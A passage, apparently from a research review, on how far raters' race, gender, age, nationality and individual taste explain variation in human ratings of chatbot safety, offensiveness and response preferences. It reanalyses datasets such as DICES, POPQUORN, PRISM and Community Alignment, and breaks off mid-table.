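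Safety experts were much stricter than crowd raters. In 30% of the 350 conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" but most of the crowd said "safe", while the opposite happened in 4%. Training in safety rules, which is not a demographic trait, may therefore affect these judgments considerably.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a large racial difference. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user gets back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Race explains about 12% of the variance in these two groups' ratings. Gender explains only about 0.4%, since 61% of women and 55% of men called the reply unsafe.

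The racial gap makes sense given the history of lynching, but its size is uncertain. With so few raters, the 34-point gap has a standard error of about 13.5 points. Even if Black and white raters did not differ on any conversation, we would expect a gap that large by chance in about four of the 350 conversations.

### Race, gender and age in combination

Homan and colleagues combined both DICES sets, for a total of 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 overall ratings. They used a multilevel model that allowed raters to differ in strictness and conversations to differ in riskiness. One version included race or ethnicity, gender, age and education as separate factors. Another let race or ethnicity interact with each of the other factors, so that being a South Asian woman could have an effect beyond those of being South Asian and being a woman.

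They present the coefficients as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and higher numbers mean stricter ratings. The model used a probit scale, on which these figures understate the true odds ratios, but they still show which effects are larger. The version with separate labels gave these results:

| Comparison | Reported odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian vs white | 3.08 | 2.17–4.39 |
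| Indigenous vs white | 2.27 | 1.24–4.23 |
| Latine vs white | 1.28 | 0.89–1.86 |
| Black vs white | 1.14 | 0.78–1.70 |
| East Asian vs white | 0.53 | 0.36–0.77 |
| Women vs men | 1.25 | 0.98–1.59 |
| Trend with increasing age | 0.67 | 0.61–0.74 |
| Rater one standard deviation stricter than average | 2.46 | 2.25–2.74 |
| Conversation one standard deviation riskier than average | 2.38 | 2.30–2.47 |

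Even after adjusting for demographics, ratings varied about as much between raters as between conversations. The difference between a fairly strict rater and an average one was larger than the difference between women and men or between Black and white raters.

Younger raters were more likely to call conversations unsafe. One passage in the paper states the opposite, but the coefficients, plot and discussion all support this direction. The lynching example was an exception, with 67% of the oldest group calling it unsafe compared with 55% of the youngest. Black raters weren't clearly stricter than white raters overall, despite the large gap in that conversation. The model could not measure well how group differences varied between conversations, because it gave each ethnic group the same effect in every conversation of a given phase or severity.

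The South Asian result is hard to interpret because the model had no separate term for country. Some raters lived in India and others in the US, so part of the difference attributed to ethnicity may come from nationality or from how the two groups of raters did the task.

Combining demographic labels hardly improved the predictions. Marginal R² rose from 0.281 to 0.297, and conditional R² stayed at 0.604. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the models with and without combined labels had roughly the same predictive power, although they emphasise the combinations. East Asian women gave fewer "unsafe" ratings than the separate labels would predict (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.23 to 0.93). South Asian women gave more (odds ratio 1.56, interval 0.87 to 2.83), but this could be chance.

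The estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating from Indigenous raters rose 33 points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with 11 points for white raters. However, there were only ten Indigenous raters. South Asian raters also seemed to react especially strongly to the third phase of data collection, which contained more unsafe conversations, but that phase used a different, entirely American pool of raters, so the conversations may not explain the stronger reaction. When Homan and colleagues measured severity by expert ratings instead of by phase, South Asian raters' extra sensitivity was small and uncertain.

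The marginal R² of 28% includes the phase of data collection as well as demographics, so it doesn't show how much of the variation in these ratings demographics alone explain. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. A rater's age and ethnicity are the same in every conversation, so demographic labels that explained so much should have shrunk the unexplained differences between raters. Those differences were no smaller than in a model without the labels, although that model probably included more raters, since 44 people hadn't reported their ethnicity.

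The most likely reason is that the calculation of marginal R² left the variance between raters and between conversations out of the total. If so, a rough estimate that includes it reduces the share explained by the labels and the phase together to about 13% on the latent scale, and the demographic part must be smaller. In the model without labels, conversations account for about 32% of the variance and raters for about 28%, by the same arithmetic.

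### Offensive comments and polite emails

POPQUORN, a dataset from the University of Michigan, shows which demographic characteristics matter for two other kinds of rating, offensiveness and politeness. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited Americans through Prolific in samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race. One sample of 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, and another of 506 rated the politeness of 3,718 emails. Each text received about seven to nine ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

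The regressions accounted for differences between texts. The table below shows how many points higher or lower each group's ratings were than the comparison group's. Asterisks mark differences that were significant at the 5% level.

| Group | Compared with | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.02 | −0.04* |
| Non-binary people | Men | −0.24* | −0.05 |
| Black | Asian | +0.18* | +0.19* |
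| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | −0.41* | +0.06 |
| White | Asian | −0.10* | +0.06* |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31* | +0.25* |
| College degree | High school | −0.02 | −0.15* |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.05 | −0.14* |

Men's and women's ratings barely differed in either task. Education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings, but people with degrees rated the emails as less polite. Hispanic and Asian raters differed on offensiveness but not on politeness. A demographic trait that helps predict one kind of judgment may therefore be of little use in predicting another, even when both concern rudeness.

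Black raters rated comments as more offensive and emails as more polite than Asian or white raters did. People aged 60 to 64 differed from the youngest group in the same way. Both groups may have perceived the texts this way, but a tendency to use the upper end of a scale would produce the same pattern.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each person rated about 50 texts, but the regressions accounted only for the text and otherwise treated each person's ratings as independent. If stable differences between raters make up 10% of the variance that remains after accounting for the text, the true standard errors would be about 2.4 times the reported ones. The gap in offensiveness ratings between Black and Asian raters would then no longer be significant at the 5% level, but the effect of education on politeness ratings still would be.

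Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the original scores for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for white raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original scores mostly reflect white people's views.

The number of raters could explain most of that gap. A typical comment had six or seven white raters but often only one Black or Asian rater, and an average of seven ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Raters in this task agreed only weakly (0.29 on a chance-corrected scale). With agreement that low, using one or two raters instead of seven would by itself reduce a correlation of 0.66 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

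Demographics also predicted scores on a reading-comprehension task that had correct answers. People with graduate degrees scored about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had only finished high school. Some demographic differences in ratings may reflect how well people understood a text rather than what they value.

### Shares of variance in ten sets of ratings

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used the same method on ten datasets, including the two from POPQUORN, to measure how much of the variation in ratings raters' backgrounds explain. They predicted each rating from the rater's recorded characteristics while allowing each text its own average rating. Seven datasets recorded only basic demographics, such as age and gender. The other three also recorded attitudes, and one of those included behaviour such as media habits.

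| What people rated | Background recorded | Variance explained by background | Variance explained by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability, 87 countries | Basic | 0.5% | 51% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | Basic | 1.4% | 44% |
| Toxicity, 87 countries | Basic | 1.7% | 42% |
| Offensiveness of comments (POPQUORN) | Basic | 2.9% | 29% |
| Social bias, US and Canada | Basic | 3.1% | 73% |
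| Sentiment, US | Basic and attitudes | 3.6% | 29% |
| Toxicity, US, 626 texts | Basic and attitudes | 4.5% | 57% |
| Irony, five countries | Basic | 9.1% | 20% |
| Social acceptability, mostly US | Basic | 9.7% | 34% |
| Toxicity, US, about 106,000 texts | Basic, attitudes and behaviour | 10.6% | 24% |

The paper's text gives the range as 1.4% to 10.6%, but one entry in its table is 0.5%. Basic demographics explained between 1.7% and 3.1% for offensiveness, toxicity and social bias. The highest figure in the table can't be attributed to demographics alone, because it comes from the dataset with the most information about attitudes and behaviour.

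Raters' demographics explained 9.7% of the variance in social acceptability ratings in one dataset and only 0.5% in another. The datasets used different raters, texts and labels, so the share that demographics explain varies even for one kind of judgment. The figures can be too high if a few people did much of the rating. If the only Hispanic man over 60 is unusually strict and supplies thousands of ratings, his personal strictness will look like an effect of ethnicity and age.

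Hu and Collier's model may also understate demographic influence, because it captures only average differences between groups. If Black raters found racist jokes more offensive than white raters did, but found crude jokes less offensive, the two differences could cancel out in the model, even though they would add up when raters chose between a racist joke and a crude one.

*Who and What?*, a 2026 study of variation in ratings, similarly argues for analysing raters and texts together rather than separately. It describes research on text-based reasons for this variation as still largely theoretical. *Whose View of Safety?*, a study of AI-generated images, also reports that group differences in perceived harm depend on context.

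For comparison, Hu and Collier applied the method to Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election, where background, including attitudes and behaviour, explained 72% of the variance. Recorded characteristics can therefore predict a decision very well when group loyalties and opinions bear directly on it, but they predict ratings of tweets or emails much less well.

A demographic trait can have a large odds ratio even when demographics explain little of the variance in ratings. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), Black raters were more likely than white raters to label a tweet sexist (odds ratio 5.5), and raters from Africa were much less likely to (0.06). Gender made no significant difference. Demographics and unexplained error together accounted for only 8% of the variance, with the rest attributed to the tweets. That 8% is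 surprisingly low, since unexplained error alone accounted for at least 24% in every dataset in the table above, so the split may depend heavily on how the model was set up.

### Agreement with a language model

Other studies measure which group's ratings a language model's ratings most resemble. If a model agrees more with white raters than with Black raters, the groups must have rated differently in some way. But as with Schäfer and colleagues' comparisons, the size of the gap doesn't measure how much of the variation among people demographics explain.

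*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models' ratings of offensive or hateful language with about 220,000 human ratings from five datasets. The models agreed more with women in four datasets and more with men in the fifth. Only the gap in agreement between white and Black raters had the same direction in all five.

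They then tested three explanations for these gaps other than demographics: that some groups received harder texts, that some individuals flagged more texts as offensive, and that some groups agreed less among themselves. These factors explained more of the variation in agreement with the models than gender and ethnicity did.

This is good evidence that a gap in agreement with a model may not be a demographic effect, but it doesn't show that demographics are unimportant. The researchers calculated all three factors from the human ratings, which gives those factors an advantage over demographic labels, which exist before any rating takes place. Strictness can also be part of a demographic effect. If experience of racism makes some Black raters more likely to flag a comment, adjusting for how often they flag comments removes some of the difference the researcher wanted to measure.

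In POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated at 0.67 with white raters' averages and 0.42 with Black raters'. These figures are almost the same as the correlations with the original Reddit scores, and unequal numbers of raters could again explain much of the gap between the two groups.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeating the draw 20 times. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. For instruction-tuned models, the racial gaps also shrank but kept their direction in every model. So the number of raters exaggerated the gaps but did not account for all of them.

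### Are the shares larger than for everyday chat?

Demographics probably explain somewhat more of the variance in safety and offensiveness ratings than in preferences about everyday chat. Basic demographics explained about 2% to 3% of the variance in most of the offensiveness and toxicity ratings, and perhaps about 10% in DICES. For chat preferences, the main example of an age difference in HUMAINE implied about 2% at most, and demographic labels did not improve predictions in PRISM.

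However, the shares for safety and offensiveness mostly reflect group differences in strictness, which would not change a choice between two equally provocative replies. But if one reply were edgy and the other cautious, a stricter group might choose the cautious one more often.

In the lynching example, the racial gap in raters' choices would depend heavily on the alternative reply. If the second reply recognised the reference to lynching and objected to it, nearly all Black raters and most white raters might prefer it, including many who had called the original reply safe. The gap in choices could then be much smaller than the 34-point gap in safety ratings. If the second reply were a stiff refusal, the white raters who saw nothing wrong with the original might prefer the original, and the gap could remain large.

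## How the responses on offer limit what demographics can explain

A rater can only choose among the responses shown. If these all express the same values, raters with different values have nothing to disagree about. Demographic labels will then explain little of the variance in choices, however much the groups' values differ.

If half the raters are believers, and 70% of believers and 30% of non-believers choose the reply to the grieving user that mentions faith over the secular one, the gap is 40 points and religion explains 16% of the variance in choices. If the religious reply were replaced with a second secular one, which suggests talking to a friend, believers might have no more reason than non-believers to prefer either reply. Religion would then explain none of the variance, and a researcher who had only this second set of choices would conclude that religion doesn't matter, even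 though the raters and their beliefs were the same.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary preference datasets have this problem because the responses come from chatbots that rarely express certain values. They compare it to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. They ran the survey of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out what people would choose from a wider range of responses.

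### A survey with contrasting responses

The survey relied mainly on two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running, international World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to "secular-rational" values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy and diversity.

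Zhang and colleagues first tested four value dimensions on about 200 people in each country, who judged responses to ten prompts and wrote their own preferred responses to four others. Two of these dimensions separated people's preferences best. The other two, individualism versus collectivism and views on gender roles, played a smaller part in the main survey.

For that survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people per country, matched to the national population by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Each participant saw 20 prompts, chosen at random, and each prompt came with four responses of two or three sentences.

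For 42 of the prompts, the responses differed on one of the two main dimensions. Two responses leaned towards opposite ends of that dimension, and a third was balanced. The fourth, called the default, was what the model Llama 3.3 70B wrote when asked only for a short answer. Participants outside the US read professional translations, except for some in India, who read English.

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 1 for a secular-rational response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one, and averaged each person's scores. They scored self-expression against survival in the same way. Their main analysis left out choices of the default response. The default usually counted as secular-rational or self-expression, so including it would have given people two options at one end of the scale and one at the other.

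### Differences within countries and between them

In all five countries, scores centred near "balanced" and spread widely in every direction. The distributions looked much the same, and Zhang and colleagues found that the two dimensions did not explain variation between countries.

This is surprising because the same dimensions explain a good deal of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey. But that survey covers how important God is in people's lives, whether abortion is justifiable and how proud people are of their nation. People who disagree on those questions may well want the same kind of wedding toast. Zhang and colleagues suggest that nationality mattered less in their study because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

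The result is good evidence that nationality has little to do with how traditional a reply people want in everyday chat. Traditional and secular replies were both available, so a lack of choice can't explain the result. Small samples can't explain it either, because the average of 3,000 people's scores has a standard error of about 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1. However, averages over many prompts could hide differences on individual prompts. For example, people in one country might prefer traditional advice about parents but not about travel, and people in another might prefer the reverse.

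The wide spread within each country is harder to interpret, because each person's score depended on few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts with responses that differed on the two main dimensions, or about seven per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. Participants in the US chose the default 61% of the time, which left about three scored choices per dimension. Participants in India chose it 35% of the time, which left four or five.

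People choosing at random among the three remaining responses would also produce a wide spread. With three choices each, their scores would average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.24. About one in seven would land in each quadrant, such as the one for people who seem both traditional and survival-oriented. The spread therefore mixes stable differences in values with noise and the luck of which prompts each person saw. One could separate the stable differences from the rest by checking whether a person's score on half of the prompts predicts their score on the other half.

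Some of the spread is probably real, since people in the preliminary study also differed along these dimensions in the responses they wrote themselves. But a real difference between two Americans may have nothing to do with their age, gender or education. Zhang and colleagues present the survey results by country, so they don't show how much of the variation within countries these traits would explain.

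Leaving out the default response also removed the clearest difference between countries:

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default response |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Random choice would give 25% in every country. Based on these percentages, country explains about 3% of the variance in whether people chose the default (0.0075 between the five countries, out of a total of 0.25). Few other figures for nationality come from people choosing among versions of the same responses.

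Nationality explains little even here, and the 3% may not be entirely about values. The style of Llama's answers may have suited American readers, or translation may have made the answers worse. If more participants in one country clicked without reading, that country's figure would also move towards 25%.

Differences within countries matter when judging a dataset. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on serving people with different values, recommends checking datasets for internal diversity as well as geographic spread. On everyday prompts like these, recruiting a broader range of people in the first five countries might add more variety than including a sixth.

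### What the 41% measures

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each. They used GPT-4o to classify whether each answer was more secular-rational or self-expression-oriented than the balanced response that participants had seen. On responses the researchers had labelled themselves, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 80% to 91% of the time.

In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. They describe this figure as the share of human preferences that the models' responses match.

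The 41% mainly shows that the models' scores sit in one corner of the scale while people's scores centre on the middle. It shows little about how much people differ, because people choosing at random would produce a figure between 37% and 40% if the lowest model scores were at the midpoint of each scale. It also doesn't mean that 41% of people liked the models' answers, because participants did not judge those answers.

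The models' position may also be less extreme than it looks. The judge had to choose which of two answers was more secular-rational and couldn't say that the question didn't apply, so a plain answer about the Normans might count as secular just because it didn't mention religion or tradition. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

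*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines claims that language models agree with one another too much. Such claims require a baseline, so estimates of the excess can virtually disappear depending on the analyst's choices. In the five-country survey, the baseline depends on leaving out the default response. Including it shifts people's scores towards self-expression, and so closer to the models.

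### Why four samples can be nearly the same response

Ordinary sampling produces candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, and at one, it picks words according to the model's probabilities.

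Sampling a model's answers at a higher temperature varies their wording more than their values. Zhang and colleagues show four answers that GPT-4o gave at temperature one to a user who said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat. All four begin "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. Raising the temperature from zero to one did not reliably widen the range of values in the models' answers.

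The alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one response lowers the chance of including similar ones. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". For the procrastinating user, one of GPT-4o's replies treated the urge to chat as a need for a break, another steered the user back to work, a third suggested trying the task for five minutes, and a fourth said that life isn't all about productivity.

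To compare the methods, Zhang and colleagues measured coverage, which is how often a set of four responses contains at least one that expresses a given value. Averaged across models, coverage of traditional values rose from 15% with ordinary sampling to 60% with contrasting responses, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

Drawing more ordinary samples would be an inefficient way to get the same variety. If each response has the same probability q of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴. Coverage of 15% implies q is about 4%, so reaching 60% would take about 23 responses per prompt.

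A demographic label can explain more of the variance when more response sets include a reply that the groups rate differently. In the grief example, religion explained 16% of the variance when the religious reply was available. Suppose the same is true for every prompt where a traditional reply is on offer, and that believers and non-believers don't differ elsewhere. Religion would then explain 2.4% of the variance overall if 15% of sets included a traditional reply, and 9.6% if 60% did.

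The responses on offer could have reduced how much demographics explained in PRISM, even though the dataset used a mix of chatbots and covered value-laden subjects. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could learn the two value dimensions from PRISM's candidate responses. They replaced the raters' judgments with GPT-4o's choices of the most traditional response in each set, or the one that best fitted one of the other three values, and trained Llama models on these choices.

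The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama directly on choices like those of a rater who cares only about tradition. When the choices were among PRISM's original responses, the trained model's answers were more traditional than the untrained model's in 53% of comparisons, where 50% means no change. When the choices were among contrasting responses to the same prompts, the figure was 82%. For survival values, the figures were 60% with the original responses and 85% with the contrasting ones.

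The paper calls the results with PRISM's responses a failure to learn, which slightly overstates the case because several were well above 50%. But the results suggest that even if a group of raters had very traditional tastes, those tastes would barely show in the PRISM data. Chen and colleagues found that demographic labels did not improve predictions of PRISM choices, perhaps partly because raters were seldom offered responses that differed in the relevant ways. However, the experiment covered only these two dimensions. PRISM's responses differed plainly in length, refusals and quality, and people of different ages or nationalities could have disagreed about those.

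### What Community Alignment can show

Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset around contrasting responses. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four responses came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was an ordinary one. In later turns, all four were designed to contrast. Raters made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. The median rater made 67 comparisons, and many made far more, so researchers can also train separate reward models for individual raters. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) does this for 200 raters.

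The 2,582 sets of responses that at least ten people judged are the most useful part of the data for measuring demographic effects. Ten people are too few to measure a group difference on any one set. With five men and five women, the gap between the sexes would have a standard error of about 32 percentage points. But a researcher can pool the sets by counting how often two raters agree when they are from the same group and when they are from different groups.

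In the earlier example of two groups that split 60–40 and 40–60, two people from the same group will agree 52% of the time, and two people from different groups 48% of the time. The difference of 4 points equals the 4% of variance that group membership explains, as it always does for two equal groups and an even overall split. Averaged over 2,582 such sets, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a label that explained even 1% of the variance would be detectable. The real sets have four options and unequal groups, so the calculation would be different, but the same method would apply.

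Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the reanalyses discussed here report this figure or any other share of the variance in choices explained by country, age, gender or politics. Without that figure, the largest dataset with contrasting responses can't yet settle how much contrast matters.

The reanalyses show only how well models fit different groups. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on English conversations from Community Alignment. They measured how much more likely the model was to produce the responses that raters chose than the ones they rejected. This margin varied considerably between education groups and tended to be smaller in groups with few raters. They found the same pattern in PRISM.

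The pattern is consistent with the earlier finding by Verhoeven and colleagues that reward models did worse on raters with at most a secondary education. But reward models can do worse on a group because of noisier choices or too little training data, as well as because of different preferences. Imai and colleagues tested on only 425 examples per dataset, so a group that supplied 8% of them would have had about 34.

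Even a full analysis of Community Alignment would have gaps. The dataset is designed to offer contrasts like the one in the grief example, but the paper's tables of raters cover age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation, not religion. PRISM records religion but seldom offers such contrasts, so neither dataset is well suited to testing whether believers and non-believers want different condolences.

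The data from Zhang and colleagues are also best suited to measuring disagreement on subjects where political party should matter least. They used a model to draft the 1,146 prompts that raters shared, and told it to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. Raters could bring up politics or religion in their own prompts, but then only one person judged each set of responses.

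Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret than comparisons within them, because raters in France and Brazil read text in different languages. The 2,582 shared sets outnumber the 1,146 original prompts, so the sets must include translations of the same prompt. An analysis could compare men and women in France on identical text, but not French and Brazilian raters.

The raters are also less varied than the populations of their countries. They all needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices, and Hindi speakers who can read English may have more cosmopolitan tastes than those who can't. Before balancing, 74% of Indian raters were under 35 and 4% were 55 or older. In the US, 77% had finished a degree or started graduate study. The balanced subsets don't correct for education or politics.

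### Whether contrast exaggerates the role of demographics

Contrasting responses may make demographics look more important than they are in ordinary use. For each prompt in the five-country survey, Zhang and colleagues chose a value dimension partly because it produced clearly distinct, equally plausible responses. For Community Alignment's shared prompts, they favoured the kinds of request on which survey respondents had disagreed most. They also asked raters to bring up something important to them or related to their values. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds relatively more moral and personal content in Community Alignment than in Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, where factual content dominates.

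Because one model wrote all the responses in a Community Alignment set, they probably differ less in quality than PRISM's did. Quality would then account for less of the variance in judgments, so a demographic label could explain a larger share even if groups disagreed no more than they did in PRISM.

How the responses are shown also matters. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with their mother normally reads one answer and may never think about whether it is traditional. Seeing the same answer next to three others written to express different values encourages people to compare the answers on those values.

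However, contrasting responses can reveal individual taste as well as group differences. Believers may disagree with one another about a religious reply as much as they disagree with everyone else. If so, contrasting responses would increase disagreement without increasing the share of it that demographics explain. The survey suggests this for nationality, since it found wide variation within countries and very little between them.

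People chose the default response more often than the 25% expected by chance in all five countries, and in the US they chose it more often than the three contrasting responses combined. They may prefer an ordinary reply because it answers the question directly, while the others have to fit in a point of view. The fact that chatbots rarely give traditional answers therefore doesn't show that most people with traditional values are unhappy with the answers they get.

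A company deciding whose ratings to collect for its existing chatbot should look at judgments of ordinary responses, such as those in HUMAINE. If demographics explain little of the variation in those judgments, the company's users mostly don't divide along group lines over what the chatbot now offers, though they might still disagree about a chatbot that offered a wider range of responses. To find out whether some users would welcome a more religious or more traditional version, the company needs data on how each group chooses among contrasting responses.

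The two kinds of evidence can also diverge over time. If a company trains its chatbot on choices among similar responses, the chatbot gets no examples of other kinds of response, and its answers become the candidates for the next round of choices. More varied data may only partly solve this. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a dataset for adapting models to the values of different countries, reports that the adapted models moved closer to their target countries but kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' value profiles. Raters choosing among those models' answers would again see much less variety than exists between the countries' values.

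## Individual taste and rating noise compared with demographic labels

Two Christians of the same age and nationality may choose differently between chatbot responses, even when the responses express different values. A researcher can find out how much demographic labels leave out by predicting people's judgments from those labels and then from their own earlier judgments. If the earlier judgments predict better, they contain stable information about the person that the labels don't.

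### Labels and identifiers in five rating tasks

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for five kinds of rating by Americans: the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets (how positive or negative they were). The offensiveness and politeness ratings came from POPQUORN, and the safety ratings from DICES. In total, 2,614 people rated 21,632 texts.

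The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict how a particular person rated a particular text. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifier such as "rater 42", or both.

They scored the predictions with macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every point on the rating scale equal weight. A model therefore can't score well by always guessing the commonest rating. The paper shows the scores in charts without printing the values, but their order is clear:

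| Information about the rater | New texts, familiar raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Demographic labels | Small gain in all five tasks | Almost no gain |
| Identifier | Much larger gain | Almost no gain |
| Identifier and labels | About the same as the identifier alone | Almost no gain |

Demographic labels did not improve the model's predictions once it had the identifier. The best scores were only moderate, which means that much of each person's behaviour remained unpredictable.

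Part of the gain from identifiers comes from learning how strict each rater is, not just their taste. Strictness cancels out when people choose between responses, so identifiers might have a smaller advantage in predicting those choices.

### Why labels helped only with familiar raters

When the test used new texts but raters the model had already seen in training, a set of demographic labels could identify an individual rater. Among the 262 people who rated offensiveness, the most common profile, a white woman in her fifties with a college degree, described 17 people. Many other profiles described only one person each. For example, only one rater was a non-binary Black person aged 18 to 24 with no more than a high-school education. A model given that profile could learn that person's rating habits without learning anything about the groups they belonged to.

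To check this, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters with a unique demographic profile to raters with a common one. Demographic labels improved predictions most for raters with unique profiles, while the gains for those with common profiles were neither large nor consistent.

Another possible explanation is that people with rare profiles may have had unusual experiences that strongly affect their ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues consider this less likely because identifiers improved predictions so much. In four of the five tasks, all the common profiles they used described white people. If most raters were white, a model that had only the text would already predict their typical ratings fairly well, leaving little for the label to add. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence on whether labels help predict the ratings of minorities.

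The test on new raters is more convincing because the model hadn't been trained on any of their ratings. For offensiveness, the researchers trained it on ratings from 183 people and tested it on 53 others. Identifiers can't help predict a new rater's judgments, but demographic labels could have. If older people in the training data had rated certain comments as more offensive, the model could have predicted the same for older people in the test group. But labels made almost no difference in any of the five tasks.

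That result is also limited because the model for the safety task had only 86 people to learn from, which is very few for estimating how several ethnic groups and age bands differ. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which labels improved predictions and identifiers made them worse, and suggest that future work examine whether the datasets or the types of model explain the difference. An identifier may only help when each person has supplied enough ratings to reveal a pattern.

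### Predicting chat preferences from past choices

Tests based on which of two chat responses people prefer come closer to measuring taste. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built such a test from PRISM. They turned the raters' scores into preferences between pairs of responses and discarded pairs with nearly equal scores. They then had Llama models of three sizes predict which response each of 378 test raters had preferred.

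They deliberately made the test hard by keeping only prompts that GPT-4o mini classified as suitable for personalisation, and only pairs on which five automatic judges strongly disagreed. This removed most pairs in which one response was plainly better, so accuracy is much lower than the 65.8% that Chen and colleagues achieved on PRISM without any information about the rater.

| Information given to the model | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
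|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic labels | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Notes about the rater from earlier conversations | 50.9% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Examples of the rater's earlier choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.25 points. For the largest model, examples of a person's earlier choices raised accuracy by 3.4 points, while demographic labels didn't help. For the smallest model, labels raised accuracy by 3.3 points and examples had no effect. A small model may be unable to infer someone's taste from a few examples, but this doesn't explain why labels helped the smallest model most. The margins may also be too narrow, because four responses to one prompt can supply six pairs, and those pairs aren't independent.

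If choices are evenly balanced, an accuracy of 57.8% corresponds to an R² of about 2.4%, compared with 0.8% for the same model without information about the rater. These figures are low for both individual taste and demographic labels. But they come from pairs that were hard for automatic judges to separate, and many of those may have been hard for raters too.

Ryan and colleagues also tested three methods for training a personalised reward model. The best on PRISM, Variational Preference Learning, turns a few of a person's choices into a numerical code and uses it to predict further choices. It reached 58.3% with the 3B model and 58.2% with the 8B model, 5 to 7 points more than the untrained models without information about the rater. Not all of this gain comes from personalisation, because the method also trains the model on other people's choices, from which it learns what PRISM raters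 generally like.

The largest model predicted the votes of Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least five times with 56.7% accuracy, which rose to 62.0% when it was given examples of their earlier choices. The margins of error were about 4 points, and the data had no demographic labels for comparison.

A rater's past choices don't improve predictions in every dataset. They added nothing to Prolific's predictions in HUMAINE, but raters there cast only about two votes each on average. Community Alignment would allow a better test because it has a median of 67 comparisons per rater.

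### Personalised chatbots two years later

A model that predicts someone's choices should also be able to write responses that the person prefers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that users themselves should judge whether it does, because even trained annotators agree only moderately about how good a personalised response is. For *PRISM-X*, 530 PRISM raters from 52 countries returned in September 2025 to judge chatbots that the researchers had trained on their ratings from 2023.

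Each person compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- The personal version learned a short numerical code for each rater from that rater's own PRISM scores, and used it whenever that person wrote a prompt.
- The pooled version learned from the same scores without knowing who had given them.
- The unmodified version was Llama 3.1 8B as its developer, Meta, had released it.
- The prompted version was a Llama model with a written description of the rater. For some people the description contained only demographic labels, and for others it included a summary of their preferences and past conversations.

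*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) had previously tested this way of building a personal version on only 76 PRISM samples from 20 users. The returning raters each held PRISM's three types of conversation and a fourth about their emotional wellbeing. They picked a favourite after the first response and rated each conversation from 0 to 100 at the end.

| Chatbot | Favourite after the first response | Final rating compared with the unmodified version |
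|---|---|---|
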